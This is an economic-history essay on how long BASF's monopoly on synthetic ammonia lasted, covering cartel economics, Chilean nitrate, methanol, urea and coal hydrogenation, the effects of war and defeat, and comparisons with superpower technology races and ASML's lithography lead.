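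How fully a plant ran also affected its cost. In 1926–27 the German works produced 88 percent of what they could, and the other countries' works 69 percent. Some of the difference arose because new plants had not been open for the whole year. Spreading Ernst's capital charge of $43.20 over the actual output gives

$43.20 / 0.88 ≈ $49 per ton in Germany

$43.20 / 0.69 ≈ $63 per ton elsewhere

At Toulouse, which ran at a quarter of its capacity in the spring of 1928, the same charge would have been about $173. These figures are based on the same construction cost for every plant, so they understate the charge at small or badly built works.

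### Prices up to 1927

Competition lowered the price of ammonia in the American refrigeration market long before it had much effect on fertilizer. Liquid ammonia had sold for 32 cents a pound in the eastern states before synthetic ammonia arrived. By about 1927 the government was buying it from Mathieson Alkali at 10½ cents, delivered in cylinders, and the lowest price in bulk was 6 cents. Chilean nitrate had been $48 a ton at American ports early in 1924, and in 1927 it was still about $45. Converted to nitrogen, the prices compare as follows:

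| Product in the United States | Price | Dollars per ton of N |
|---|---|---|
| Ammonia in cylinders, before synthesis | 32 cents a pound | 780 |
| Ammonia in cylinders, about 1927 | 10½ cents a pound | 255 |
| Ammonia in bulk, lowest price | 6 cents a pound | 146 |
| Chilean nitrate, 1927 | $2.25 per 100 pounds | 288 |

Part of the difference between $146 and $288 went to turning ammonia into a solid fertilizer and shipping it. But the difference suggests that an efficient producer could earn a great deal as long as Chile's costs kept the fertilizer price up. Two American officials, Bain and Mulliken, calculated in 1924 that Chile could cut the price of its nitrate to about $35 a ton, or $224 per ton of nitrogen, if its government gave up all taxes on nitrate and its producers accepted very small profits. Ernst had no doubt that the makers of synthetic nitrogen could match that price.

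Nitric acid was at the turning point. Ernst quotes a 1927 comparison by the chemist C. L. Parsons, in which a ton of strong acid cost $23.60 plus the price of 606 pounds of ammonia. From Chilean nitrate at the current price it cost $63.90. The two methods therefore cost the same when ammonia was at

($63.90 − $23.60) / 606 ≈ 6.65 cents a pound

Ammonia at 6 cents was just below that, so American explosives and dye makers now had a reason to give up nitrate, unlike at the prices of 1923 or 1924.

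Price mattered more to I.G. Farben than its exact share of the market. If all 440,000 tons of German synthetic nitrogen had sold at the American price of nitrate, they would have brought in about $127 million a year. This rough estimate is high because Germany sold most of its nitrogen in other products and to other customers. A 10 percent fall in price would have reduced revenue as much as losing 44,000 tons of sales, twice what Billingham could make in 1927.

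### More capacity than customers

Ernst expected such sales to keep growing. World demand was rising by about 100,000 tons of nitrogen a year, and he thought there was room for everyone already in the industry. He cited Colonel Pollitt, whose part in the Oppau visit an MP had questioned in Parliament. Pollitt argued that the world's population had more than doubled between 1800 and 1900 and that harvests would have to keep pace.

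Ernst's own figures gave reason for doubt. The synthetic ammonia plants already running could have made 129,000 tons more than they did in 1926–27, and builders were adding 256,000 tons of capacity. Billingham planned another 75,000 tons after that, and Norsk Hydro's conversion would add about 105,000 to what its arc furnaces made:

129,000 + 256,000 + 75,000 + 105,000 = 565,000 tons

With demand growing by 100,000 tons a year, the new supply would have taken more than five years to absorb. Replacing Chile's remaining 298,000 tons would have used only about half of it.

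Output soon grew faster than Ernst's estimate of demand. The British Sulphate of Ammonia Federation put world production in the year to June 1928 at 1,657,300 tons of nitrogen, up 34 percent from the year before, according to a May 1929 newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. The Federation's figures are not strictly comparable with Ernst's, because it probably used long tons of 2,240 pounds and it counted production, whereas Ernst's total was closer to consumption. Some of the increase may therefore have gone into warehouses. Chile also increased its output, to 390,300 tons, so the new plants were not simply replacing Chilean nitrate.

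A company that has built an ammonia plant has little reason to close it when prices fall. The money is already spent, and as long as the price covers coke, power and wages, each ton sold helps to pay off the debt. A private owner might stop production when the price drops below those running costs, but a government that wanted the plant for wartime might keep it running. If Caro was right about the political motives behind most of the new factories, low prices would not get rid of the surplus quickly.

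In 1929 and 1930 crop prices collapsed, and farmers cut their spending on fertilizer just as many of these plants were opening.

### How a cartel can replace a technical lead

A producer that has lost its monopoly can still earn high profits if its competitors agree to hold back their output. Suppose, with invented figures, that one company can make 500,000 tons of nitrogen a year at a running cost of $100 a ton, and that its rivals together can make 400,000 tons at $150. Customers want 700,000 tons. If everyone competes, the price falls to about $150, since the rivals would rather sell at that price than stand idle. The cheaper company sells all it can make and earns

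500,000 × ($150 − $100) = $25 million

The rivals sell the other 200,000 tons and earn nothing towards the cost of their plants. Now suppose they agree on a price of $220. Customers reduce their purchases to 650,000 tons, of which the cheaper company gets 350,000 and the rivals 300,000. The earnings are then

350,000 × ($220 − $100) = $42 million

300,000 × ($220 − $150) = $21 million

The lower-cost company sells 30 percent less and earns 68 percent more. Neither side needs secret knowledge for this to work. The company's low costs still help it, because it can credibly threaten to flood the market if the others demand larger quotas.

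The high price also attracts newcomers. If a new plant's running cost is $150 and its capital charge is $43, its owner makes $27 on every ton at the cartel's price. The cartel then has to give the newcomer a quota or fight it on price. BASF's secrets and know-how kept newcomers out until 1921. By 1930 anyone with enough money could buy a process from Montecatini, Nitrogen Engineering or Casale's company, among others. A nitrogen cartel could therefore last only as long as it kept admitting new members or governments kept the newcomers' products out.

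Events followed this pattern fairly closely. I.G. Farben and ICI, the owner of Billingham, reached an understanding on nitrogen at the end of the 1920s. In 1930 they joined other European producers and Chile in an international cartel, which set quotas and prices. The members could not agree on terms for the following year, and the cartel lapsed in 1931. Prices fell, and in 1932 the European producers revived the cartel. Chile later reached an agreement with them.

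### I.G. Farben's nitrogen income

Nitrogen was one of I.G. Farben's most profitable businesses in the late 1920s, but its earnings from nitrogen fell heavily after 1929. This suggests that the cartel did not fully make up for the loss of the company's technical lead. Leuna ran well below capacity, and the company turned part of the works over to making synthetic petrol.

This does not mean that the cartel failed. The Depression would have reduced fertilizer sales even if BASF had still been the only producer of synthetic ammonia, and it would still have had to compete with Chilean nitrate and ammonia from coke ovens. Prices fell when the cartel lapsed and were steadier after its revival, which suggests that it earned its members some income they would have lost under open competition. The amount is hard to estimate because farm incomes and currencies were also changing.

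The home market probably did more than the international cartel to protect I.G. Farben. German nitrogen producers sold through a common syndicate, and by the early 1930s the government was restricting imports. Exports were 19 percent of output in 1925. At that share, German producers could have lost every foreign customer and kept about four-fifths of their sales. As other countries built more plants, I.G. Farben depended more on arrangements that any established industry might have obtained, even without having invented the process.

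### Chile

Chile lost its German customers first, and it lost them before any other country could make synthetic ammonia on an industrial scale. The British blockade stopped the shipments, and by the time it ended German plants could supply most of what the country needed. Elsewhere Chile did well for several more years. Ernst gives these imports of Chilean nitrate, in tons of nitrogen:

| Country | 1913 | 1925 |
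|---|---|---|
| Germany | 133,200 | 4,200 |
| United States | 89,400 | 193,900 |
| France | 55,400 | 56,000 |

Increased American purchases offset about four-fifths of the loss in Germany. American farmers kept buying nitrate because their country's synthetic ammonia plants did not yet supply them.

The Chilean government charged an export tax of $12.30 on each long ton of nitrate, which raised nearly $25 million in 1926 and about $900 million over fifty years. At that tax rate, the nitrate that Germany no longer bought would have brought in about $9 million a year. The tax also made the industry easier to undercut. Ernst reproduces the costs of one of the better nitrate works, which came to $37.57 a ton loaded on a ship in Chile. Mining and refining accounted for $11.61 of this, less than the tax.

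New extraction methods offered only limited relief. The American Guggenheim family had spent $30 million on a plant to extract 600,000 tons of nitrate a year by a more efficient process. Ernst calculated that capital charges would add $9 to the cost of each ton from the new plant, compared with about $1 at the old works, whose owners had paid off their investment long ago. The new process therefore had to save about $8 a ton in operating costs just to match the old works.

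Chilean nitrate exports fell after 1929 to a small fraction of their earlier level by 1932. In 1931 the government gave up the export tax and took a half share in a new company, Cosach, which combined most of Chile's producers. Cosach had heavy debts and few customers, and the government dissolved it in 1933.

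## Whether ammonia synthesis was a general-purpose process

I.G. Farben could switch part of Leuna to making petrol because an ammonia plant's compressors, converters and hydrogen generators suit other reactions that go better under pressure. By 1932 the company was also using such equipment to make methanol and urea. If it had kept finding new products and making them before its competitors did, losing its ammonia monopoly would have mattered much less.

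### The three marks of a general-purpose technology

*General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) used the term general-purpose technology for the few technologies that seem to drive whole eras of growth, such as the steam engine, the electric motor and the computer. Such a technology has three features: many industries use it as an input, it has plenty of room for improvement, and it makes research and development more productive in the industries that use it. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call this last effect innovational complementarity. The electric motor had this effect because engineers could redesign both the machine and the factory once each machine could have its own motor.

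Ammonia synthesis had room for improvement. Bosch attributed the rising output of BASF's large converters between 1917 and 1931 to better linings, better materials and purer gas. The converters also came to need less steel per ton of nitrogen.

Ammonia synthesis fits the description of a general-purpose process less well in its range of uses. Its customers, from farmers to ice works, could already get ammonia or nitrate from older sources. Synthesis gave them a larger and eventually cheaper supply of chemicals they already knew how to use.

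The effect of ammonia synthesis on invention in other industries is harder to judge. The best example is probably plant breeding. Older kinds of wheat and rice grew tall and fell over when farmers gave them a lot of nitrogen, so cheap fertilizer made it worthwhile to breed varieties with short, stiff stems. But those varieties spread mainly in the 1960s, long after BASF had lost its monopoly.

High-pressure catalysis, the wider method of running reactions under pressure over a catalyst, is a better candidate for a general-purpose process. The method predates BASF's work. *Friedrich Bergius and the Rise of the German Synthetic Fuel Industry* (Stranges, 1984) describes how the Russian chemist Vladimir Ipatiev began combining organic compounds with hydrogen at 100 to 120 atmospheres in 1903. Ipatiev's steel tube held about 26 cubic centimetres, and a reaction took between six hours and three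 days. BASF later ran this kind of chemistry continuously in a converter 8 metres tall.

Some of what BASF developed for ammonia was useful elsewhere. Its engineers had to build their own measuring instruments, but Bosch said that most of these instruments were on sale by 1932. One, which detected traces of oxygen from the heat they gave off over a catalyst, could also detect petrol vapour in air. Steininger, writing in *The Anthropocene Review*, calls the reactors and catalysts a "technological platform" that helped the petrochemical industry make fuels, plastics and drugs. Though varied, these products came from chemical works and oil refineries. High-pressure converters were of no use to a textile mill, unlike electric motors.

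### Methanol and urea

BASF's chemists tried combining hydrogen with carbon monoxide early in their high-pressure work. They got a mixture of alcohols and other liquids, and the company patented the method in 1913. Only in early 1923 did they realize that they could make large amounts of methanol, an alcohol that serves as a solvent and a raw material for plastics, if they kept iron away from the reaction. The reaction is

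CO + 2H₂ ⇌ CH₃OH

Three volumes of gas become one, so pressure helps even more than it does with ammonia. For one part carbon monoxide to two parts hydrogen, and so long as methanol is a small share x of the gas, the equilibrium relation reduces to

x ≈ (4/27) × K × P²

Doubling the pressure P therefore quadruples the share of methanol, while it only about doubles the share of ammonia.

Ammonia makers already had compressors and converters that could handle the pressures needed to make methanol. But BASF's iron catalyst, which it had tried hard to keep secret, was no use for methanol. The methanol catalyst contained zinc and chromium oxides, and the chemists also had to keep the gas from touching iron walls. BASF now credits its experience with high pressure and catalysts for its methanol process. That is fair, but by the mid-1920s several competitors had similar experience.

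Patart, of the French Powder Service, applied for a patent on methanol synthesis in 1921. By about 1927 Commercial Solvents in Illinois had switched its planned ammonia plant to methanol, and Du Pont was making methanol in ammonia converters at Belle. BASF had started making methanol in 1923, so its lead over the Americans was about four years, half as long as its lead in ammonia. Bosch thought that high-pressure plants were making at least 40,000 tons of methanol a year by 1932, and said that methanol had become one of the cheapest products of the chemical industry.

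BASF's lead in urea lasted longer. Urea forms from ammonia and carbon dioxide:

2NH₃ + CO₂ ⇌ CO(NH₂)₂ + H₂O

At 130 to 140 °C in a closed vessel, the reaction that forms urea stops at about 40 percent of the possible yield. If the mixture cools slowly, the water in it turns most of the urea back into the starting materials. BASF therefore distilled off the unused gases under pressure and recovered them, using heated compressors to keep them from solidifying. According to Patart, no other company had fully worked out the process by 1924. Du Pont did not make urea at Belle until the 1930s.

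But urea was a modest business. Oppau made about 40,000 tons a year, and pure urea is 46.7 percent nitrogen:

40,000 × 0.467 ≈ 18,700 tons of nitrogen

That was about 15 percent of the nitrogen Oppau had fixed in 1926–27. Competitors may have been slow to follow partly because farmers could already buy ammonium sulphate.

### Petrol from coal

Coal hydrogenation turns coal into oil by heating it with hydrogen under pressure. The German chemist Friedrich Bergius, an outsider, began developing it in 1912–13. At his plant at Rheinau he mixed powdered coal with heavy oil and pumped the paste into reactors at 400 to 500 °C and 150 to 200 atmospheres. Stranges reports that Bergius's company had run out of money by 1920, so it sold foreign rights. In 1921, a Royal Dutch Shell subsidiary bought half of the company that held these rights.

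BASF bought in on 26 May 1925 for 2.85 million marks. It then owned 30 percent of the international company directly, and 40 percent of another firm that owned half of it:

30% + (0.40 × 50%) = 50%

Bergius had not studied how different catalysts affected the reaction, and he had tried to make petrol from coal in a single step, which gave a small yield of poor quality. By 1926 a team under Matthias Pier had divided the process into two stages, one to turn coal into heavy oil and another to break the oil down into petrol. Pier's team also found that metal sulphides made good catalysts because the sulphur in coal did not poison them. BASF's experience with catalysts helped it to improve the process Bergius had invented.

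I.G. Farben built its first synthetic petroleum plant at Leuna in April 1927. By 1931 the plant could make 300,000 tons a year, but Bosch put the company's actual petrol output at 120,000 tons. The petrol cost 190 marks a ton, more than twice the price of imported petrol.

ICI bought control of the British rights in February 1927 and finished a plant at Billingham in October 1935, eight and a half years after Leuna. Much of this delay was commercial, since ICI had access to the process throughout but built the plant only after the British government had promised a tax advantage for home-produced petrol.

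| Product | BASF or I.G. Farben began | Others began | Gap | Business for the pioneer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonia | September 1913 | Syracuse, August 1921 | 7.9 years | Very profitable until the late 1920s |
| Methanol | 1923 | Commercial Solvents and Du Pont, by about 1927 | About 4 years | Soon cheap and competitive |
| Urea | Early 1920s | Du Pont, 1930s | About 10 years | Small beside ammonia |
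| Petrol from coal | April 1927 | ICI, October 1935 | 8.5 years | Far more expensive than imports |

BASF took the lead again with each product, but its leads lasted longest where competitors had little reason to hurry. Competitors soon wanted to make methanol, and they could follow BASF quickly because they had already learned to make ammonia.

I.G. Farben probably did better from selling coal hydrogenation than from using it. Most of the large oil companies acquired the process to treat difficult crude oils. In 1929 Standard Oil of New Jersey paid about $35 million in its own shares for the rights outside Germany, roughly fifty times what BASF had paid for its stake four years earlier. Not all of the payment was profit, because I.G. Farben had spent heavily on the process in the meantime. BASF, by contrast, had refused to license ammonia synthesis.

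### Why BASF's engineers kept looking for uses

In "Technological Momentum in History" (1969), the historian Thomas Hughes explained why one high-pressure product led to another. BASF had trained a large staff and built huge works for ammonia, mostly in wartime. After the war, the staff's skills and equipment suited few other tasks, so they looked for problems that high pressure could solve, and found first methanol and then petrol. Hughes called this momentum, meaning that a company finds it harder to change direction as it commits more people, money and reputations to a technology. He saw I.G. Farben's earlier commitment to high-pressure technology as one reason it signed a contract in December 1933 in which the Nazi government guaranteed a price and a market for Leuna's petrol.

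Bosch's behaviour fits this explanation. Stranges writes that Bosch made coal hydrogenation a "personal crusade" and pushed it through even though his executive directors objected to the cost.

But the project also made some financial sense at first. Bergius's co-director said that Germany was importing 2.5 million tons of petroleum a year for 500 million marks, or 200 marks a ton. Rheinau's reported costs work out at 109 to 145 marks per ton of liquid products. Even at the 190 marks that synthetic petrol eventually cost, a producer could have hoped to break even. The comparison is rough because the imports included other products besides petrol. Still, a company with no attachment to high pressure might have taken the same risk in 1925. Synthetic petrol later cost more than twice as much as imports, so the import price must by then have been below 95 marks. Momentum therefore better explains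 why the project continued than why it began.

### Leading sectors and widespread use

Ding (2021), in *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, asks how new technologies change the economic ranking of the great powers, and applies his answer to competition between the United States and China in AI. He argues against the leading-sector theory, which holds that a country rises by dominating invention in a few new, fast-growing industries and earning monopoly profits there until other countries learn to make the same products. George Modelski and William Thompson, two of the theory's main proponents, write that one economy "literally dominates the leading sector during its phase of high growth".

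Ding argues that the larger gains from a general-purpose technology come later and go to the country that spreads it through the most industries. This requires many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to different uses. Where it was first invented matters much less.

Germany's chemical industry is a favourite example of the leading-sector theory. In 1913 Germany made 140,000 tons of dyes, more than 85 percent of the world's output. Ding argues that chemistry did most for the economy after 1914, when its methods spread to food, glass, metals and oil refining. He thinks the United States gained most from this because it turned chemical engineering into a separate profession. In the 1920s the Massachusetts Institute of Technology taught students to break any chemical process into standard steps, such as distilling or filtering, so an engineer trained in one industry could use the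 same steps in another.

Ding's other evidence concerns productivity. The United States overtook Britain in productivity before 1914, although it had only seven dye makers that year. Germany narrowed the gap with Britain but did not close it. Ding credits the American rise mainly to machine tools, which were used much more widely in American factories, although British makers built them to a higher standard. In 1907 American industry used about 2.8 times as much mechanical power per hour worked as German industry. The American chemical industry employed 40 percent of all research scientists in 1920, but even in the 1920s it contributed only 7 percent of the country's growth in total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and capital do not explain.

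His study of this period ends in 1914, less than a year after Oppau opened, so it does not test ammonia.

A supporter of the leading-sector theory could answer that productivity is the wrong measure of a great power. Synthetic ammonia had helped Germany through the blockade. In the Second World War, twelve hydrogenation plants provided most of the German military's fuel, and the Science History Institute's *Not Counting Chemistry* credits them with keeping Germany in the war. Such plants could be among a country's most important even if they lost money in peacetime.

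The American comparison is also open to question, because the United States had plenty of oil and gas and a very large home market. Invention & Technology's *America's High-Tech Triumph* suggests that the country would have built a powerful chemical industry even without inventing chemical engineering. Ding is not entirely consistent about Germany either. In the summary of his thesis, which has the same title as the paper, he writes that both America and Germany overtook Britain. If Germany did, its dominance in chemicals could have been part of the reason.

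The military answer is convincing, but it does not show that monopoly profits made Germany rich. Even at the American price of nitrate, Germany's synthetic nitrogen in 1926–27 would have sold for only about 530 million marks. That was less than 1 percent of Germany's national income of around 70 billion marks, and profits would have been smaller still. Most of the nitrogen went to German farmers, who could have imported nitrate at a higher cost.

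### Which description fits

Synthetic ammonia was a leading-sector product. One company in one country made it first and earned high profits, which fell once foreign firms learned to make it. High-pressure catalysis was more general, but it was used far less widely than electricity or machine tools. It is best described as a general method within the chemical and oil industries.

The dates of the ammonia plants show that BASF kept a valuable product to itself for seven years and eleven months. If ammonia synthesis had been a general-purpose technology, the length of this monopoly would have been a poor measure of Germany's position, because Germany could have lost the monopoly and still gained the most by using the technology in more industries than other countries did.

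A latecomer without an ammonia plant could import fertilizer and get most of the benefit to its farms, as long as the sea routes stayed open. To benefit from the wider method, a country needed engineers who could apply it to new products. Du Pont had such engineers because it had struggled with the converters at Belle, and it was making methanol about a year after the plant opened.

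## Whether Germany's defeat explains the short lead

BASF's monopoly of synthetic ammonia lasted nearly eight years, and Germany fought and lost a world war during that time. The Allies used BASF's patents, sent engineers through its works and got it to help the French state. The case may therefore be a poor guide to how long a lead lasts when nobody breaks it by force.

Separating the effects of the war from those of the defeat helps test this objection. The war gave other governments a reason to want ammonia. It also led the United States and Japan to take over BASF's patents in 1917, when Germany was still undefeated. The defeat opened Oppau to Allied visitors, gave France the power to get its November 1919 agreement, and let the Allies keep the patents they had seized. If the defeat ended the monopoly, rivals who got nothing from Oppau should have achieved ammonia synthesis much later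 than those who got something from it.

### Work that began before the Armistice

According to Travis, General Chemical had been studying high-pressure synthesis since 1913. Claude filed his first patent in March 1917. Casale filed his in Italy on 18 July 1917 and, according to *Non-BASF Ammonia Technologies*, in France on 19 October, five days before German and Austrian troops broke through the Italian lines at Caporetto. Neither Claude nor Casale can have been counting on a German defeat. Fauser came later, but he worked alone in his garden at Novara, using a 250 mm cannon as a converter, and apparently had none of the information that others had brought back from Oppau.

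A simple check is to exclude every plant that had help from Oppau. That rules out Syracuse, because General Chemical received details of BASF's catalyst in 1919, along with Billingham, Toulouse and the small American plants that used the Washington laboratory's process. A strict count also excludes Montereau, since Claude toured Oppau in 1919, although he had already chosen his method. The first rival would then be Casale's 2-ton converter at Terni in September 1922, and BASF's monopoly would have lasted nine years. On this count, the visits to Oppau shortened the monopoly by about thirteen months.

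The check exaggerates the value of the visits because it assumes that General Chemical would have made no progress without the catalyst details. It also leaves out the seized patents, which might have let BASF sue Casale.

### What the Allies learned from Oppau

Billingham owed more to the defeat than any other private plant. During the war Lord Moulton, who ran Britain's explosives supply, decided that British chemists were too far behind for Britain to rely on synthetic ammonia. By March 1918 researchers tentatively thought a commercial plant was possible, but chemists at University College London had made only a small amount of ammonia in the laboratory. Within 24 hours of the Armistice, Brunner Mond asked Moulton to send a commission to Oppau.

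Five men examined the works from the end of April to 5 June 1919. French officials, protecting their own country's commercial interests, stopped them from dismantling any equipment. The visitors locked their notes and drawings in a railway wagon, but thieves sawed through its wooden floor and stole them. The party still learned that BASF's production costs were far lower than the Allies had estimated during the war. This may have been as useful to Brunner Mond's directors as the lost drawings, because it showed that the process could be profitable in peacetime.

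Brunner Mond still could not design a high-pressure converter, even with research details from its American partners. In the autumn of 1920 two Alsatian engineers, August Koebele and René Adler, approached the company. They said they had worked with high-pressure plant at Oppau and Leuna, and offered detailed drawings of Leuna. Brunner Mond paid them on 20 December, built an experimental plant at Runcorn in 1921 and then modelled Billingham closely on Leuna. Travis dates Billingham's first ammonia to 1923, about a year earlier than Grace's Guide does. He also rejects a 1925 charge that the British government had sold the company secret information about the process. The purchase gives him some support, since a company that already had everything it needed from an official report would hardly have paid for drawings.

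Companies also commit industrial espionage in peacetime by buying drawings from a competitor's former staff. Germany's defeat probably made it easier, because Alsace had passed to France and the two men had less to fear from a German court. But even at Billingham, the part of the plant that gave the most trouble came from a source that Germany might also have failed to control if it had not been defeated.

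The Toulouse plant would not have had its contract with BASF without Germany's defeat. But it started up five years after Montereau and made its first ammonia with Casale's equipment, so France would have acquired the process just as early without Toulouse.

The effect of the catalyst samples is harder to judge. General Chemical already knew that iron was the right main metal, so without the samples it could have found what to add to it in fewer trials than BASF had needed. It seems reasonable to guess that this work would have delayed Syracuse's opening by one to three years, to between 1922 and 1924.

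### Patents that nobody seized

The patents support the objection more than the visits do. Their seizure stopped BASF from suing those who had learned to make ammonia by other means, although nobody learned how from the seizure itself. If BASF had kept its rights, Claude and Casale would have risked a lawsuit in every country where it held patents. A French government adviser had already rejected Claude's claim to very high pressure because of BASF's earlier patents. BASF would therefore have had some basis for a lawsuit, though the rejection does not prove that Claude was infringing those patents.

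Germany itself is the best place to see what intact patents could do. BASF was the only producer there for about 14 years. Then a group of coal-mining companies failed to agree with it on a licence and paid for a process of their own. In 1925 the Mont Cenis company commissioned Friedrich Uhde to design the converter, and Ivar Cederberg, who had studied catalysts at Norsk Hydro, provided the catalyst. The first plant was in full operation in 1928, with four converters that could each make 25 tons of ammonia a day. If they ran for 350 days a year, that came to

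4 × 25 × 350 × 0.82 ≈ 28,700 tons of nitrogen

which was more than Billingham could make in 1927. The Mont Cenis companies had needed about three years, with no seized patents and no official tour of Oppau.

However, BASF's patents seem to have limited what its competitors could do. Royal Dutch/Shell, which used the process at IJmuiden in the Netherlands from 1929, later raised the pressure from 100 atmospheres to 150 and then 300. Travis links this change to the expiry of certain BASF patents in 1926 and 1927. Customers in Germany also ordered three Casale plants in 1927. The timing suggests that where BASF's patents remained in force, they kept high-pressure competitors out until they expired. The delay in Germany also came about partly because German works already supplied nearly all the nitrogen that German farmers bought, which left little room for a newcomer.

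The patents would not have protected BASF for as long in France, where the main ones were due to expire in 1923 and 1924. Claude already had a plant running at Montereau in 1922. Even if BASF had kept all its rights and won every case, it probably could not have stopped him for more than about two years.

### The explosion, inflation and tariffs

Several other events of the early 1920s could have shortened BASF's lead, including the explosion at Oppau on 21 September 1921. Workers there were using explosives to loosen a caked store of ammonium sulphate and ammonium nitrate when part of it detonated, killing more than 500 people and wrecking much of the works. The explosion cannot have ended the monopoly, because Syracuse had started up 44 days earlier. German output of fixed nitrogen still rose that year. BASF had Oppau running again within months, and Leuna was far enough away to be unaffected.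 Any customers BASF could not supply had little chance of finding synthetic ammonia elsewhere, since Syracuse made so little.

The mark lost almost all its value between 1921 and November 1923. Its fall made German exports cheaper for foreign buyers, which should have discouraged new producers abroad. But it also made it harder for BASF to pay for a plant in another country that might have let the company keep some of the foreign business. By the time the currency was stable again, plants were running in the United States, France, Italy and Japan. Inflation may therefore have reduced BASF's influence over how the industry spread, but German output still grew much faster than any other country's.

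Tariffs and other protection for home producers mattered more after 1925. A tariff can keep a costly plant in business, but it does not provide the knowledge needed to build one. Protection therefore helps explain why Germany's share of world output fell in the later 1920s, but is less useful for explaining why the first foreign plant opened in 1921.

### Without the defeat, and without the war

What follows is inference. If the war had ended in a negotiated peace in November 1918, with BASF's patents restored and Oppau closed to visitors, Syracuse would have been the easiest target for a lawsuit because its design was closest to BASF's. Billingham would have lost the most, since its owners had the least work of their own to build on. Claude, Casale and Noguchi would have continued much as they did, but with a greater risk of lawsuits.

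Without the war, the rivals would have lacked most of their early support. Idros was founded in 1916 to supply the Italian navy with hydrogen, and Casale took up ammonia when Italy was short of nitrates and wheat, partly because the closure of the Dardanelles had cut off Russian and Romanian grain, as Francisci and Travis explain. Congress would have had no reason to vote money for nitrates in 1916. General Chemical had begun before the war and might have continued, but with Chilean nitrate freely available it would have been in no hurry.

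| Plant | What happened | War but no defeat (estimate) | No war (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syracuse | August 1921 | 1922 to 1924, later if BASF sued | Mid to late 1920s |
| Montereau | 1922 | 1922 to 1924 | Mid to late 1920s |
| Terni | September 1922 | 1922 to 1925 | Late 1920s, if at all |
| Noguchi's plant | About September 1923 | 1923 to 1925 | Late 1920s |
| Billingham | 1923 or 1924 | 1927 or later | About 1930, probably under licence |
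| Toulouse | April 1927 | Probably never | Probably never |
| Mont Cenis | 1928 | About 1928 | About 1930 |

On these estimates, BASF's monopoly would have lasted 9 to 11 years without the defeat and perhaps 12 to 15 without the war. The war therefore did more than the defeat to shorten it. But the war also expanded the industry, and without it BASF's ammonia business would probably have been much smaller. Germany's capacity for synthetic ammonia probably grew more than fortyfold between the end of 1913 and the end of 1918, counting works under construction.

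The figure for a world without war is the least certain, because BASF might have chosen to end the monopoly itself. The cyanamide process spread from its first large factories in 1905 to three continents by 1912, in peacetime, because its owners sold licences. I.G. Farben later licensed ammonia synthesis without giving up control. When Norsk Hydro adopted the Haber-Bosch process in 1929, I.G. Farben took a quarter of its shares and control over its output. BASF could have offered similar terms to other foreign firms before they had another source for the technology.

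### How quickly other technology leaks out

Eight years may not be short compared with other leads. The economist Edwin Mansfield's *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) used data from 100 American firms. Rivals learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months on average. Details of how a new product or process worked generally reached them within about a year.

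BASF's competitors did not have the details of its catalyst until 1919, more than five years after it opened Oppau in September 1913. Part of the reason must be that the war blocked the usual ways that secrets leak. For over four years, BASF's chemists could not take jobs with British or French companies, and foreign customers and suppliers could not visit its works. The war thus protected the secret for most of the time before Germany's defeat exposed it. Without the war, BASF would have had its patents for longer but might have lost its secrets sooner.

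Mansfield's survey covers the spread of information, which comes well before production. General Chemical needed about two years to open a plant after learning the catalyst's composition. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measures how long researchers took to cite earlier work, which is closer to measuring use. The most common lag between firms was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology, but citing an idea is easier than building a factory to use it. Both studies also draw on American companies, so they give little guidance on one country's lead over another. An average firm's new product was also probably much easier to copy than a plant that handled hot hydrogen at 200 atmospheres.

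### Races between the superpowers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists the approximate lead that one country had over the next in six twentieth-century technologies in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about what might happen if machines became much more capable than people. The two countries were the United States and the Soviet Union in every case. The table adds ammonia for comparison.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap, months |
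|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |
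| Synthetic ammonia | Germany, 1913 | United States, 1921 | 95 |

Bostrom's table dates the Soviet fusion bomb to 1953, but his 36-month gap fits the more advanced design that the Soviet Union tested in November 1955.

The six gaps average about 26 months, and BASF's monopoly outlasted all of them. None of the six leaders had lost a war to the country that caught up. This is fairly strong evidence that a lead of eight years or less can be explained without a defeat. The evidence is weaker than it looks because many of the followers benefited from espionage, as Bostrom notes, and because both governments were willing to pay almost any price to catch up, while few companies would have spent as freely to make fertilizer.

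The list is also limited to technologies that both superpowers wanted and eventually mastered, so a lead that was never closed could not appear in it. It also records first dates and ignores scale. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that people remember the race for nuclear weapons because a country either has them or does not. For most technologies the amount matters too, and it mattered a great deal even for missiles. The two countries' first intercontinental missiles were four months apart on Bostrom's list, yet the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) cites a 1961 American intelligence estimate that the Soviet Union had four of them, against about forty in the United States.

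The time between the first and second countries to acquire a technology is also a poor guide to how fast it spreads afterwards. In 1964, China became the fifth country to test a fission bomb, 15 years after the Soviet Union. Japan was the fifth country to make synthetic ammonia, about two years after the United States. Governments tried to keep the bomb from spreading, while Casale was trying to sell his ammonia process to any buyer.

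### A lead that has lasted longer

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, an essay on competition in AI, opens by claiming that commanding technological leads have always eroded, and gives Britain's early monopoly on machinery as an example. This may be true, but a lead can last a very long time before it erodes. Bostrom mentions that China kept its monopoly on silk for more than two thousand years.

Chip lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon, is a modern example. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light. The Dutch company ASML shipped its first pre-production machine of this kind in 2010, and chipmakers began mass production with its machines in 2019. At the end of 2025 no other company was selling one. ASML's lead had by then lasted about 15 years counting from 2010, nearly twice as long as BASF's, or about six years counting from 2019. No war protected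 or shortened it, though export controls have affected who can buy the machines.

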